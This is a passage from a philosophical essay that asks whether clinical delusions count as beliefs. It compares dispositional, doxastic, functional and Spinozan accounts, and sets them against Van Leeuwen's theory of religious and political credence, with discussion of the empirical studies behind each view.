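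Porcher describes Schwitzgebel's example of a teacher who defines a prime number as any positive integer that can be divided evenly only by 1 and itself. The number 1 fits this definition, but if a pupil asks whether 1 is prime, she promptly says that it isn't. Does she believe that every number that fits her definition is prime? She confidently says so when she gives the definition, but confidently denies it when asked about 1. Giving her a confidence of 0.5 would wrongly suggest that she hesitates.

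A patient may be unsure of his delusion, or he may be an in-between believer, with only some of a believer's tendencies. After treatment, a man who rates his conviction at 50% may be unsure whether anyone is following him, and so take a few precautions just in case. But most of the London patients were sure of their delusions, so uncertainty can't explain why many of them did little in response. They might still have been in-between believers, because a patient's rating shows mainly what he is disposed to *say*, and someone could give a rating of 100% but have few of a believer's other tendencies.

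### Tumulty's version

On Schwitzgebel's theory, a nurse may tell colleagues on the next shift that a man believes his wife is an impostor if they know not to expect too much consistency from him. Tumulty argues that "believes" ought to mean more than this. Speakers use the word to hold people to a standard as well as to describe them. If someone praises veganism while eating a pastrami sandwich, his friends will point out the inconsistency, and he will usually feel that he should explain himself, change his mind or stop eating the sandwich.

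Tumulty holds that some tendencies matter more than others, as does whether the person can bring the rest into line. She calls a use of "believes" *aspirational* when it describes someone who does not yet fit the profile of a believer but recognises the standard and could come closer to meeting it. With help, some patients can work out whether to give up a delusion or live up to it, so it is appropriate to say that they believe it. Tumulty thinks that most patients can't do this, and that saying they believe their delusions is at best a convenient shorthand. In her reply to Bortolotti, Tumulty (2012) calls such patients "not-quite-believing".

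She may be too pessimistic about how many patients can respond to correction. Her 2011 article is mainly about delusions with a single topic, such as Capgras and Cotard. Patients with persecutory delusions can often discuss their evidence with a therapist, and their conviction tends to fall during treatment. Many of them would probably qualify for at least the aspirational use.

### The patient who eats the food

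Bortolotti's example of the patient who eats the food is only a sketch, so suppose that we know more about her. Sealed meals are available on the ward, and nobody has put pressure on her to eat. Her tendencies are as follows:

| Tendency of someone who believes that the nurses are poisoning her food | Does the patient have it? |
|---|---|
| Says so sincerely | Yes |
| Warns other patients | Yes |
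| Draws conclusions from it, such as that poison caused her stomach ache | Yes |
| Refuses the food or asks for a sealed meal | No |
| Feels afraid at mealtimes | No |
| Distrusts the nurses in other matters | No |

Egan could say that she bimagines that the nurses are poisoning her. Her state affects what she says and infers, as a belief would, but like an imagining it has little effect on her meals or her feelings. This description fits the table, but it doesn't help predict what she would do if a nurse offered her a tablet.

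On Frankish's account, she accepts that the food is poisoned as a premise for talking and arguing, but she eats it because at the first level she is confident that it is safe. So if she is given the tablet and acts without thinking, that confidence should guide her, and she will probably swallow it. If someone asks her to decide aloud whether to take it, she is more likely to reason from the delusion and refuse. Frankish would also expect her to have some motive for accepting the premise, such as wanting the doctors to take her complaints seriously. If that motive disappeared, she should gradually stop saying that the food is poisoned. Dub would instead look for a persistent feeling that something is wrong with the food.

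Schwitzgebel would say that she is in between believing and not believing, and would point to the table as the best answer to the question. This is compatible with what Egan and Frankish say, because Schwitzgebel describes the overall pattern of her tendencies without trying to say what produces it. She might have half of the tendencies because of a policy of acceptance, or because of an ordinary belief with an unusual obstacle.

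### Excusing conditions and missing tendencies

A doxasticist would look for an excusing condition, perhaps that the patient is so depressed that she doesn't care whether she dies. As Tumulty grants in *Delusions and Dispositionalism about Belief*, a lack of motivation can sometimes stop a tendency from showing without removing it, just as an engine without fuel is still disposed to run and will do so once the tank is filled.

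But she cites research on schizophrenia suggesting that a lack of motivation sometimes has a cognitive cause. Patients may have trouble seeing a benefit as important or keeping it in mind. If a man does not look for his wife because he can't hold on to the thought that she is missing, he also lacks other tendencies that come with believing it, such as worrying about her. His lack of motivation is then a sign that he does not fully believe she is missing. Treating the apathy might help tell the two kinds of patient apart. If the man's motivation for other things returned and he still did not look for his wife, apathy was probably not what had stopped him.

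Feelings raise a similar problem. Tumulty mentions two studies in which 30% of Capgras patients felt friendly towards the supposed impostor. Bayne and Pacherie reply that feelings are not an essential part of the profile of any belief. Porcher explains why this may not help them. A patient who lacks one of the five tendencies in a profile still has four, but if the theorist cuts the profile to three and the patient lacks one of those, he has only two. Removing feelings therefore makes each missing action a larger share of the profile. Porcher's argument holds for patients who also fail to act on their delusions, but a patient who lacked *only* the expected feelings would fit the reduced profile completely.

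Unexpected feelings can also be evidence of belief. One of the friendly patients said he was grateful to his absent wife for arranging such a nice substitute. Tumulty cites him as someone not distressed by her disappearance. But his gratitude makes sense only if he took his wife to be gone and the woman in front of him to be her replacement, so it seems to be a tendency he shares with a believer.

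Tumulty also relies on the interviews in which Buchanan's team presented 79 patients with a hypothetical fact that contradicted their delusion. She would expect someone who believed the delusion to explain the contradiction in a way that fitted the delusion, but only one patient did. This is some evidence that many patients lack this tendency, though one hypothetical question is a weak test. Many people with ordinary beliefs would also dismiss a hypothetical objection, and patients with persecutory delusions do explain away real events, such as getting home safely.

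### Whether partial belief explains enough

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bortolotti (2012) and Tim Bayne and Anandi Hattiangadi (2013) raise a different objection to in-between belief. They argue that delusions play the role of beliefs in explaining and predicting what people intentionally do. For example, a woman's belief that her neighbours are spies can explain why she moves house. Saying that she is in between believing and not believing it would leave the move puzzling.

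Schwitzgebel can agree about this woman, because she has most of the tendencies of a believer. The objection is weaker for the patient who eats the food. A new nurse who heard that this patient believed the food was poisoned would wrongly expect her to refuse it. So the usefulness of "believes" in explaining behaviour supports doxasticism only about patients who act on their delusions.

Noordhof thinks that we can usually say something more informative than that a person half believes a claim. He discusses Schwitzgebel's example of Juliet, who says that people of all races are equally beautiful but responds more strongly to beauty in white people. If she wants the approval of liberal friends, she may secretly believe that white people are more beautiful. If she has no such reason to hide her view, she may believe what she says but have feelings that don't match it. These explanations predict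 different behavior when her friends are away, while saying that she half believes the claim doesn't predict either behavior. It seems worth looking for this kind of explanation for delusions, too, before concluding that a person half believes one, though there may not always be such an explanation.

Porcher concludes more generally that philosophers must choose between doxasticism and Schwitzgebel's theory, because the theory does not allow them to say without qualification that most delusions are beliefs. "Belief" is a vague word, and ordinary usage has no hidden rule that settles every case, so he thinks there is no plain yes or no answer to whether a Capgras patient believes that an impostor has replaced his wife. This goes too far if he means every Capgras patient. A vague word still has clear cases, and the 84-year-old who threatened to report his wife to the police seems to be one.

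Bortolotti also has a practical reason to prefer a yes or no answer. Whether a patient really believes a delusion can affect whether others regard him as responsible for what he did, or as able to make his own decisions about treatment. It is unclear what a court should do if he partly believed it. According to Porcher, Schwitzgebel replies that these questions often *should* be hard, and that a theory that makes them easy is probably too simple. Bortolotti herself wrote in 2009 that clear-cut cases are rare and that people can endorse a delusion to different degrees. Courts can still set a threshold for something that comes in degrees, just as the law limits how drunk a driver can be.

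## Religious and ideological credence

A person may say in church every Sunday that God sees everything, and live the rest of the week as if nobody were watching. Like the patient who eats the food, she says one thing and does another, though she isn't deluded. The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen thinks that many religious people hold their doctrines with an attitude different from ordinary belief. He calls this attitude "religious credence" in *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief* (2014), and he developed the theory in a 2023 book, *Religion as Make-Believe*. Philosophers often use "credence" to mean a degree of confidence, but he does not. He compares the word "belief" to "jade", which turned out to cover two different minerals.

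The theory concerns a person's attitude to a claim, whatever the claim is about. A student who has misread his textbook may think Mao's policies caused no famine, and will drop the idea when someone corrects him. A committed Maoist may hold the same view with reverence, as part of who he is. Van Leeuwen would say the student has a factual belief and the Maoist may have a religious credence. The theory doesn't imply that religious claims are false, and Van Leeuwen accepts that some religious people factually believe their doctrines.

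### Three marks of factual belief

Van Leeuwen's marks of factual belief are roughly strict versions of action guidance, integration and evidence responsiveness. First, a factual belief guides behaviour in every practical setting where its content is relevant. In a 1996 experiment by Golomb and Kuersten, adults pretended to have a picnic with children, using Playdough for cookies. The children were surprised when an adult really bit into the Playdough. They had kept track of what it was even while pretending, whereas they would treat it as a cookie only during the game.

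Factual beliefs also govern other thinking by supplying the background for inferences among a person's other attitudes. Someone who imagines Michelangelo's *David* falling off a boat will go on to imagine it sinking, because she believes that the statue is marble and that marble sinks. Her imaginings do not influence her factual beliefs in the same way, so she won't come to believe that the statue is at the bottom of the sea.

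The last mark of a factual belief is that it tends to give way to contrary evidence, whether the person likes it or not. A traveller who thinks that Germany still uses the Deutschmark will stop thinking so when he sees euros in the till. This condition is stronger than the capacity for revision that Flores requires, because the belief must actually tend to disappear. According to Schwitzgebel's review of *Religion as Make-Believe* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Van Leeuwen adds in the book that factual beliefs are involuntary, while religious credences are in some sense chosen.

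Van Leeuwen argues that many religious attitudes lack all three of the original marks. Astuti and Harris asked Vezo people in Madagascar whether a dead person could still see or think. Participants were more likely to say yes after a story about a ritual than after a plain description of a corpse. The Itza', a Maya people, say that some humans turn into animals, but do not worry that their pork might once have been a person. People who expected computers to fail on 1 January 2000 changed their minds when little happened, but members of doomsday cults have sometimes become more committed after the predicted day passed.

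These examples vary in strength. The corpse may have made the Vezo think of the body, and the ritual may have made them think of the spirit, in which case they were answering two different questions. The Itza' may think such transformations are too rare to worry about, just as most people eat in restaurants although they know food poisoning happens. The doomsday cults are harder to explain in such ways, but they show only that some religious convictions persist despite contrary evidence, as many prejudices do.

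### Three marks of religious credence

A religious credence is more than an attitude that falls short of factual belief. Van Leeuwen gives it three marks of its own:

- It has a perceived normative orientation, which means that people take an action to be good because the credence guides it. Late medieval Christians who tried to relive Christ's life and suffering thought this made them more virtuous. Nobody feels virtuous for acting on the belief that the shop shuts at six.
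- It allows free elaboration. In a sermon of 1741, Jonathan Edwards told his congregation that God was angrier with many people now living, doubtless including some of those present, than with many already in hell. This fits the Bible, but nothing in the Bible implies it. By contrast, someone who believes that there are almonds in the cupboard doesn't go on to believe that there are cashews too.
- It is vulnerable to special authority, the authority of someone whom the community reveres and has given a special role. A church may dismiss its pastor for an affair, but a company is unlikely to dismiss a computer consultant for one, because the affair has no bearing on what the consultant knows.

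To support the last of these, Van Leeuwen cites a 2011 study by Sauvayre of people leaving cults. In 71% of cases, a conflict of values, such as the discovery that the guru had behaved immorally, triggered the final doubts. Van Leeuwen concludes that evidence was not what mattered to these people. But if someone factually believes that a guru is enlightened, the guru's bad behaviour is evidence against that belief, so a factual believer might well have left at the same moment and for the same reason.

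### "Think" and "believe" in five countries

If people recognise a difference between the two attitudes, they may use different words for them. In 2021 Heiphetz, Landers and Van Leeuwen examined collections of American English and asked people to complete sentences. Participants tended to write that Zane "believes" that Jesus turned water into wine, but that Nick "thinks" that George Washington was the first president. Van Leeuwen, Weisman and Luhrmann, in *To Believe Is Not to Think*, then ran similar tasks in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu, using a local pair of verbs in each place, such as *rènwéi* and *xiāngxìn* in Mandarin.

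In the first study, 344 people chose "thinks" or "believes" to fill the gap in each of 25 sentences, 10 about Christian or Buddhist claims and 15 about matters of fact. In the second, 388 other people filled the gap in their own words. In the third, 328 people read pairs of short stories with the same last sentence. In one pair, Kerry refuses aspirin for her headaches because her medical school teaches that water is the cure, while Terry refuses it because her church teaches that prayer is. Participants chose whether each woman "thinks" or "believes" that aspirin is not a cure.

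The table gives the regression coefficients. A coefficient of zero would mean that people used "believe" equally often in religious and factual cases, and a positive one means that they used it more often in religious cases.

| Site | Choice between two verbs | Free choice of words | Stories with the same last sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Ghana | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.02 (not significant) |
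| Thailand | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| China | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Vanuatu | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| All sites | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

The pattern is consistent, though it weakens in the third study, where the result for Vanuatu only just reached significance (*p* = 0.049). Van Leeuwen and colleagues suggest that people in rural Ghana, where talk of the supernatural is common, may have a more matter-of-fact attitude to it. If so, religious credence is more typical of some societies than of others. The exception in Ghana may also be an accident of the experiment, since a small follow-up with Ghanaian undergraduates did seem to find the pattern.

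One rival explanation is that "believe" expresses lower confidence. Van Leeuwen and colleagues reply that people would then have used it more for obscure facts than for well-known ones, and they did not. This evidence is indirect, because a sentence about an obscure fact, such as that bronze contains more copper than tin, doesn't show how sure the character is. Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo (2025), in *Evidence for Multiple Kinds of Belief in Theory of Mind*, examined confidence more directly in three studies of 1,843 American adults. They give the example of Jane and Jack, who both believe that a Republican will win the next election. Jane has studied the matter and uses her belief to predict what markets will do, while Jack's belief expresses his political identity. Participants attributed different kinds of belief to people like Jane and people like Jack even when the content and certainty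 were the same, so confidence is probably not the whole explanation.

The difference might also lie in the topic. Szocik argues in *A Failed Reactivation of Enlightenment Criticism of Religion by Van Leeuwen* that religious credences differ from factual beliefs in content, not attitude. The stories about Kerry and Terry count against this, since both women reject aspirin as a cure. But the rest of Terry's story is about a church, and people may write "believes" there out of habit, because creeds and sermons use the word, which would produce the same results without any difference in attitude. This habit would explain less of what Vesga and colleagues found, because they distinguished beliefs by their purpose rather than by whether they are religious.

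Even if ordinary speakers distinguish two attitudes, they could be wrong about the mind, as people once were when they thought the sun went round the earth. Vesga and colleagues accept that how people think about belief and how belief works are separate questions, and claim only indirect support for the view that there are several kinds of belief.

### Why religious convictions come and go

Neil Levy, who also criticised Currie's account of delusions, agrees that religious people often don't act as one would expect from what they profess. But in *Religious beliefs are factual beliefs*, he denies that explaining this requires a second attitude, distinct from factual belief. He argues that beliefs about ordinary facts also depend on context. For example, adults who have studied mechanics at college still fall back on intuitive physics when they predict how an object will move. Levy thinks religious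 ideas are likewise harder to bring to mind and think with outside religious settings, and so seem less true there. He also argues that religious beliefs often do guide behaviour.

Van Leeuwen, in *Two Paradigms for Religious Representation*, replies that the doctrine of the Trinity may be hard to think with, but the idea that God is watching is not. He cites a 2015 study in which Duhaime gave Muslim shopkeepers in Morocco a choice involving a gift to charity. All those who chose while the call to prayer was audible took the most generous option, but fewer than half of those who chose in the next 20 minutes did so. The idea of God is unlikely to have become harder to think with in that time, so difficulty is unlikely to explain the difference. Van Leeuwen instead compares religious people to children on a playground. A child who hands over a red block when asked for a cookie during a game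 will not do so once the game is over.

This is a good objection to Levy's explanation, but explaining the shopkeepers' behavior does not require a special attitude, because reminders affect plain factual beliefs too. A man may know for weeks that his smoke alarm needs a battery and buy one only when the alarm beeps. Van Leeuwen also cites evidence that people in predominantly Christian American states look at less pornography than other Americans on Sundays but more on other days. That evidence compares states, so the people who abstain on Sundays may not be the ones who look at more during the week.

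Van Leeuwen also replies that Levy's examples are not factual beliefs in his technical sense. The belief that a task was dull is partly an evaluation. But if a belief stops counting as factual whenever it varies with the setting, it is trivial that factual beliefs do not vary. The interesting claim is then that a great many everyday beliefs fit the definition. Beliefs about mundane things such as cupboards and currencies probably do. Schwitzgebel doubts that this holds for beliefs people care more about, such as a mother's belief that her teenage daughter has a great eye for fashion. People partly choose such convictions and ignore some of the evidence against them. If religious attitudes are often like this, they are in-between cases of belief and not a second kind of attitude.

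Schwitzgebel's review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews also objects that Van Leeuwen pays too little attention to weak belief. One member of an evangelical church described a shock from a coffeemaker as a demonic attack, but also repaired the coffeemaker. Someone who was 75% sure about the demon would sensibly do both. Schwitzgebel further objects that people usually feel they have to reconcile their religion with their other beliefs. A person can believe that the earth is billions of years old and *imagine* that it is young without any conflict. Yet most people who say they believe the creation story seem either to reject the science or to read the story as a myth. This would be puzzling if religious credence were as separate from factual belief as imagining is. Schwitzgebel presents this as a testable conjecture.

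Van Leeuwen has at least one apparent counterexample in Marcus Ross, a young-earth creationist who earned a doctorate in geoscience with a dissertation on marine reptiles that died out 65 million years ago. Van Leeuwen infers that Ross's religious credence had no influence on his scientific work. But perhaps Ross believed that the earth was young and accepted the standard dates only for the purposes of the dissertation, as a lawyer accepts that her client is innocent. In that case, his acceptance of the science would be confined to one setting, rather than his creationism.

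Resistance to evidence may not show much about the attitude either. *Religious credences as hinges* (2025), a commentary on the book, argues that religious credences closely resemble what some philosophers call hinges, basic commitments that people take for granted when they weigh evidence. A standard example is that the earth existed long before one was born. Hardly anything would persuade most people to give this up, but it would be odd to conclude that they only make believe it is true.

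### Costly actions

The most direct challenge to Van Leeuwen's theory comes from what people do for their religion. In *Disbelief in Belief* (2016), the philosopher Maarten Boudry and the biologist Jerry Coyne argued that most religious people believe what they profess in the ordinary sense, and that the theory conflicts with much religiously motivated behaviour. They added that resistance to refutation is typical of irrational beliefs in general. Bortolotti argues similarly about delusions when she compares them to superstition and prejudice.

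Van Leeuwen had already considered the objection that people die for their religion and so must believe it. Following Dennett, he answers that their willingness to die is evidence against the objection. If someone threatened to kill him unless he denied that leaves grow on plants, he would deny it at once. He concludes that a person who would rather die than deny a religious claim must have a different attitude to that claim than he has to the claim about leaves.

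This answer does not account for the consequences each person expects. A martyr who factually believed that God eternally punishes those who deny him would have an excellent reason to choose death, while someone lying about leaves would expect no such punishment. The difference in behaviour could therefore come entirely from the content of the belief.

Van Leeuwen's answer for less extreme cases is better. He thinks that a challenge to someone's religious identity itself activates credences. Anyone who checks whether a believer is acting on her faith creates such a challenge, and so will tend to find that she is. He compares this to opening a refrigerator to see whether the light is always on. Public sacrifice is therefore weak evidence of factual belief, as the person may be showing loyalty to the group.

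The important cases are those in which nobody is watching. Suppose a mother is alone at night with a very sick child and prays instead of phoning a doctor. She gains no social standing by praying, and she may lose her child. It is hard to see why she would do it unless she took prayer to be the better treatment. Van Leeuwen could say that she is one of those who factually believe their doctrines. He also describes an *extremist credence*, which has the features of religious credence but guides action in every setting and governs other thinking. If that is her attitude, it does almost everything a belief does except respond to evidence, and doxasticists would call it an irrational belief.

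The dispute is then mainly about how many religious people are like this mother and how many are like the Sunday churchgoer. Schwitzgebel points out that the book offers no systematic evidence on the proportions. The critics also disagree about Van Leeuwen's motives, though these have no bearing on whether the theory is true. In *Tonia Lombrozo at NPR* (2014), a post on his blog Why Evolution Is True, Coyne suspected him of trying to support religion, whereas Szocik treats the theory as a revival of the Enlightenment's attack on it.

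### Political convictions as signs of loyalty

In *Religion as Make-Believe* (2026), a piece about his book, Van Leeuwen extends the theory to politics. He thinks that people become polarised over questions such as climate change partly because claims that evidence ought to settle have become markers of identity. (In 2014 he reserved the term "religious credence" for attitudes that depend on a special authority, which leaves out some forms of nationalism.)

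On this view, professing a conviction signals loyalty to a group, much as wearing a team's colours does. A claim that everyone accepts on the evidence cannot do this, because agreeing with it would not distinguish members from outsiders. A claim that outsiders find absurd works better, and it is a more credible sign of loyalty if the person loses something by professing it. This would explain why some groups insist on claims that have so little evidence behind them. But someone can signal loyalty without any conviction, as when a football fan shouts that the referee is blind. To have a credence, the person must also sincerely hold the claim in some way.

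Researchers have tried to separate signalling from conviction by paying people to answer correctly. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), John Bullock and his colleagues asked Americans factual questions that Democrats and Republicans tend to answer differently, such as how unemployment had changed under a particular president. Small payments for correct answers narrowed the gap between the parties by more than half. When the researchers also paid a smaller amount for saying "don't know", the gap narrowed by about 80%.

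The natural interpretation is that much of the gap was cheerleading, and that many people knew or suspected their unpaid answer was wrong. But paying for "don't know" had an extra effect, which suggests that many participants had no settled view and guessed in their party's favour. Someone who distrusts official statistics might also give the official figure for the money without believing it. The results may not extend to more lurid claims. In 2018 the political scientist Adam Berinsky found little sign that people who endorsed political rumours, such as that Barack Obama was a Muslim, were only expressing their loyalties.

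Van Leeuwen's theory could accommodate the effect of payment, since the offer of money might move people from a setting where loyalty matters to one where accuracy does. However, the experiments do not show whether the unpaid answers expressed credences, were guesses, or only signaled support for a side. They do show that people's statements about politics are poor evidence of their beliefs when nothing depends on what they say.

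### How credence differs from delusion

Religious credence and delusion differ most clearly in their social support. A religious credence ties a person to a group that shares it, and leaders and rituals help to sustain it. By definition, a person's community does not share their delusion, so the delusion cannot signal membership. It often isolates the person instead, as with the London patients who stopped meeting their friends. The signalling theory therefore explains very little about delusions, and the DSM's exemption for articles of faith at least roughly follows a real difference in what sustains the two kinds of conviction.

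It is less clear that religious credences are more a matter of choice than delusions are. Van Leeuwen asked a recent convert to Christianity why he had adopted his beliefs, and the man replied, "I wanted that as part of my life." Patients don't take up delusions in this way, and they cannot end them by deciding to. But a convert may be a special case. Someone raised to fear hell may find that fear about as hard to give up as a patient finds a delusion.

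Distress separates delusions from religious beliefs even less well. Persecutory delusions are usually frightening, but nearly all the patients interviewed in Copenhagen found something good in their psychosis. Religion gives many people comfort and direction, but it can also frighten them, as Edwards presumably meant his sermon to do.

Some delusions also resemble religious credences in how they work. Schreber's conviction that he had to redeem the world gave his life a direction, and he elaborated on it freely. If he was right that it could never influence his worldly behaviour, it had most of the features of a religious credence. It lacked a special authority, since no church had taught it to him and no leader could have talked him out of it.

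Persecutory delusions are different, because they guide action in many settings and patients draw inferences from them. They therefore have the first two marks of factual belief, though they respond badly to evidence. Van Leeuwen describes healthy people's intuitive beliefs about physics in much the same way. They operate in every setting and govern what people imagine, but education does little to change them. He calls these beliefs close cousins of factual beliefs, and by the same standard persecutory delusions should be close cousins too.

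## What standard of belief each account applies

Whether persecutory delusions are beliefs or only closely related states depends on how strictly one requires a belief to respond to evidence. Many other disagreements about delusions have a similar source. Philosophers on both sides often name the same requirements for belief but apply them differently, and they sometimes use one name for several requirements.

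### What "integration" covers

When philosophers complain that a delusion is badly integrated or circumscribed, they may have any of five requirements in mind, of which only the first two belong to integration in the narrow sense:

- Consistency with other beliefs. The woman who said that her husband was dead, and also that he was a patient in her hospital, did not meet this.
- Use in inference. A patient who never drew any conclusion from his delusion would not meet this.
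- Stability across settings. DS called his parents impostors when he saw them, but not when he spoke to them on the telephone.
- Fitting emotion. Some Capgras patients are calm about the disappearance of their real wife.
- Fitting action. Some patients eat the food that they say is poisoned.

A delusion can meet some of these requirements and not others. The man who took his wife for a former colleague reasoned from his delusion and was angry when she tried to kiss him, yet he was willing to go home with her. A delusion can also meet a requirement only partly. Bongiorno (2021), in *Spinozan Doxasticism About Delusions*, notes that patients with a single delusion generally elaborate on it only when someone asks them why, whereas many patients with schizophrenia do so unprompted. A man who draws conclusions only under questioning uses his delusion in inference, but much less than he would use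 a belief about where he had parked his car.

The main accounts differ in what they require of a belief and how strictly they require it, and three require unusually little. Miyazono's standard concerns only what a state is *supposed* to do. Bongiorno explores the theory that people believe every claim they consider. Ganapini, in *A Minimalist Threshold for Epistemically Irrational Beliefs*, looks at how people react to contradictions they notice.

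| Account | What a belief has to do | How strictly |
|---|---|---|
| Van Leeuwen (factual belief) | Guide action in every relevant setting, supply premises for other thinking, give way to evidence | Very strictly |
| Tumulty | Come with fitting actions, thoughts and feelings | Fairly strictly, and some tendencies matter more than others |
| Schwitzgebel | Come with fitting actions, thoughts and feelings | By degrees, so a person can partly believe something |
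| Noordhof | Combine with desires to produce action in the widest range of settings | Strictly, but with allowance for excusing conditions |
| Flores | Respond to evidence | The person needs only the capacity |
| Bortolotti | Have some links to other attitudes, some sensitivity to evidence and some potential to affect behaviour | Loosely, though people must also endorse the content |
| Clutton | Dispose the person to feel assent whenever she considers the claim | Strictly, but with few other demands |
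| Miyazono | Do the usual work of a belief | It need only be supposed to |
| Bongiorno | Be true or false, and be *able* to come from perception, affect action and serve as a premise | Very loosely |
| Ganapini | Lead the person to deal with contradictions she notices | Strictly, but the demand itself is small |

### Four ways of using a requirement

Suppose a man says that an impostor has replaced his wife but does not look for her. Whether he believes it depends partly on how one uses the requirement that beliefs guide action:

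- *Every belief must meet it.* Then he does not believe that his wife is gone.
- *Most of a person's beliefs must meet it.* Then he may believe it, as long as he acts on most of his other beliefs, such as that the kettle is hot.
- *A belief would meet it if nothing interfered.* Then he may believe it if he would look for her once, say, his depression lifted.
- *A belief is supposed to meet it, even when it malfunctions.* Then he may believe it even if he would not look for her in any circumstances.

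The simple arguments that delusions are not beliefs depend on the first use. Under the third use, someone who argues this also has to show that nothing is interfering, which is much harder than observing that the man stays at home.

The second use is closest to the interpretationist idea that one can attribute beliefs only to someone who is generally rational. A man with one narrow delusion and an otherwise ordinary mind meets this requirement, whereas someone whose delusions affect most of his thinking may not. This is odd because philosophers usually think that elaborated delusions are the better candidates for belief. The requirement can show that the man has beliefs, but not that his delusion is one of them, and it was probably never meant to decide such cases.

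Flores uses the requirement about evidence in the third way, and Ganapini has two objections. The first is that some conditions damage a capacity rather than just mask it. An opera singer with cancer of the vocal cords would sing again if the cancer went away, but for now it has damaged what she sings with. Similarly, a man may be so depressed that he can't take in any evidence that people love him. He seems to believe that nobody does, although at his worst he lacks the capacity to correct this. Flores could say that he keeps the capacity, because he would change his mind if he were well. But in that sense the singer can still sing too, and having a capacity would require very little.

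Ganapini's second objection is that imaginings can meet the condition too. A child who pretends that a banana is a telephone will stop when the game is over, so she seems to have been able to revise her imagining all along. This objection is less convincing than the first. The child knew throughout that it was a banana, and she stops because the game has ended, not because she has received new evidence.

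### Miyazono's comparison with a diseased heart

In 2018 Miyazono argued that delusions are beliefs because they have the functions of beliefs, such as responding to evidence and guiding action, even though they fail to perform some of them. On this account, a delusion is like a diseased heart, which is still a heart even if it pumps badly or not at all, because its function is to pump blood.

"Function" here means proper function, which is what a state or mechanism was selected or designed to do, whether or not it does so now. Animals have hearts today because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood. People may likewise have a capacity for belief because their ancestors' beliefs tracked the facts and helped them act. Miyazono can therefore accept nearly everything anti-doxasticists say about how badly delusions work. He can also say what is wrong with a delusion, namely that it is a harmful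 malfunction. López-Silva and colleagues complain that Bortolotti's modest doxasticism leaves this unclear.

The comparison with a stopped heart is less helpful when we don't already know what kind of thing has gone wrong. A surgeon can recognise a stopped heart by its shape, its position and the vessels attached to it. A delusion has no such marks, so we would have to find out which mechanism produced it. If it comes from the mechanism that normally turns experience into belief, it is a malfunctioning belief. If Currie is right that it comes from imagination, it is a malfunctioning *imagining*, and the comparison supports his view equally well. In Capgras delusion, the evidence that patients are responding to an abnormal experience slightly favours Miyazono's view, but an abnormal experience could also prompt someone to imagine things.

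The same difficulty arises for the patient who eats the food. However much we learned about what she tends to say, do and feel, Miyazono would still need to know where her state came from to judge whether it is a belief, while Schwitzgebel would say its origin is irrelevant.

Defining belief by its proper function also sets no lower limit on how badly a belief can work. A heart that will never beat again is still a heart. By analogy, a state that had no effect on what someone said, felt or did could still be a belief if the right mechanism had produced it, but there seems to be little reason to call it one. No known delusion is like this, because patients at least report their delusions, but the example suggests that a belief must perform some of its function.

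Two further problems concern the history of selection. Some beliefs may exist partly because they comfort people. If so, BX's conviction that he was still in a happy relationship may have been performing its function, and Miyazono would have to find the malfunction elsewhere. The second problem comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who imagined lightning assembling, by chance, an exact copy of him from the matter in a swamp. The copy would talk and act just as he did, but it would have no history of selection, so nothing in it would have a proper function. Someone who thinks the copy would have beliefs should reject the claim that every belief needs such a history.

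### Spinozan doxasticism

On the Spinozan theory of belief, which Levy used against Currie, people automatically believe any claim they consider and need further effort to reject it. Bongiorno does not try to prove the theory, but asks what would follow if it were true. The argument is short:

1. Anyone who entertains a claim believes it.
2. Anyone who has a delusion entertains its content.
3. Therefore, anyone who has a delusion believes it.

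The theory would also help to explain why delusions persist. People who are distracted or under pressure are less able to reject what they have automatically believed. Patients are often in this position, since they may have strange and frightening experiences and their attention goes to anything connected with the delusion. While J.K. had Cotard delusion, she was slower to name the colour of printed words related to death than of other words. This difference disappeared after she recovered. Her doctors also considered the claim that she was dead, but on this theory they had enough spare attention to reject it at once.

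Bortolotti compares delusions with other stubborn beliefs but does not explain why any of them are stubborn. Bongiorno offers an explanation that also covers contradictions. If people must believe a claim before they can reject it, they will often hold conflicting beliefs, which they may store in separate groups and use in different settings. This could explain why a man says his wife is an impostor but still treats her as his wife.

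However, the evidence for the theory is mixed. In a 1990 experiment by Gilbert and colleagues, participants read made-up definitions of Hopi words, such as "a twyrin is a doctor", and then learned whether each was true or false. When a tone task interrupted them at that point, they were worse at remembering that false definitions were false, but no worse at remembering that true ones were true. Bongiorno acknowledges that Nadarevic and Erdfelder got very different results from similar experiments in 2019. In a 2005 study by Hasson and colleagues, distraction had this effect only for statements that are uninformative when false, such as that a certain person walks barefoot to work.

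The theory also needs to explain why a Capgras patient doesn't come to believe every odd idea that crosses his mind. Bongiorno suggests that the patient is overloaded mainly when he sees his wife, and that he is then thinking only about her. This explanation won't work for Cotard delusion, in which everything may feel unfamiliar all the time. Bongiorno accepts that Cotard patients may have other bizarre beliefs that never show because nothing makes them relevant, but that would be very hard to test.

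Even if the theory is true, it makes the conclusion less interesting, because it implies that J.K.'s doctors also believed she was dead, if only for an instant, and that anyone who reads about her does too. It also implies that people who read novels believe what they read. An anti-doxasticist could accept all this and still ask whether J.K. had the kind of belief that people keep and live by, which was the original subject of the dispute.

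### Ganapini's minimal rationality

Ganapini thinks belief requires only a little rationality. A person need not respond well to evidence. But if she notices that two of her beliefs conflict, she must feel uncomfortable and try to restore coherence, even if she does this badly, for example by avoiding the evidence, inventing an explanation or keeping the two beliefs apart. By contrast, a film director making two films can imagine incompatible things on the two sets without ever feeling any need to reconcile them.

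Many delusions pass this test. In a 1994 case, a woman said that an impostor had replaced her son. When someone pointed out how alike the two men looked, she answered that the impostor had eyes of a different colour and was less brawny, and that her real son would not kiss her. Her reasons were bad, but she evidently felt she needed some. Ganapini also cites Wang's avoidance of evidence that she was alive. Unlike Flores, Ganapini thinks Wang's capacity to respond to evidence was impaired, but that the conflict still troubled her. This claim requires less of Wang than Flores's does and is easier to establish.

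The test would count against calling a delusion a belief if the patient noticed a contradiction and was content to leave it. But it is hard to apply to double bookkeeping, because people can separate two sets of thoughts to cope with conflicting beliefs, and they also normally keep what they imagine separate from what they believe. The Copenhagen patient who easily kept two worlds apart might have been doing either.

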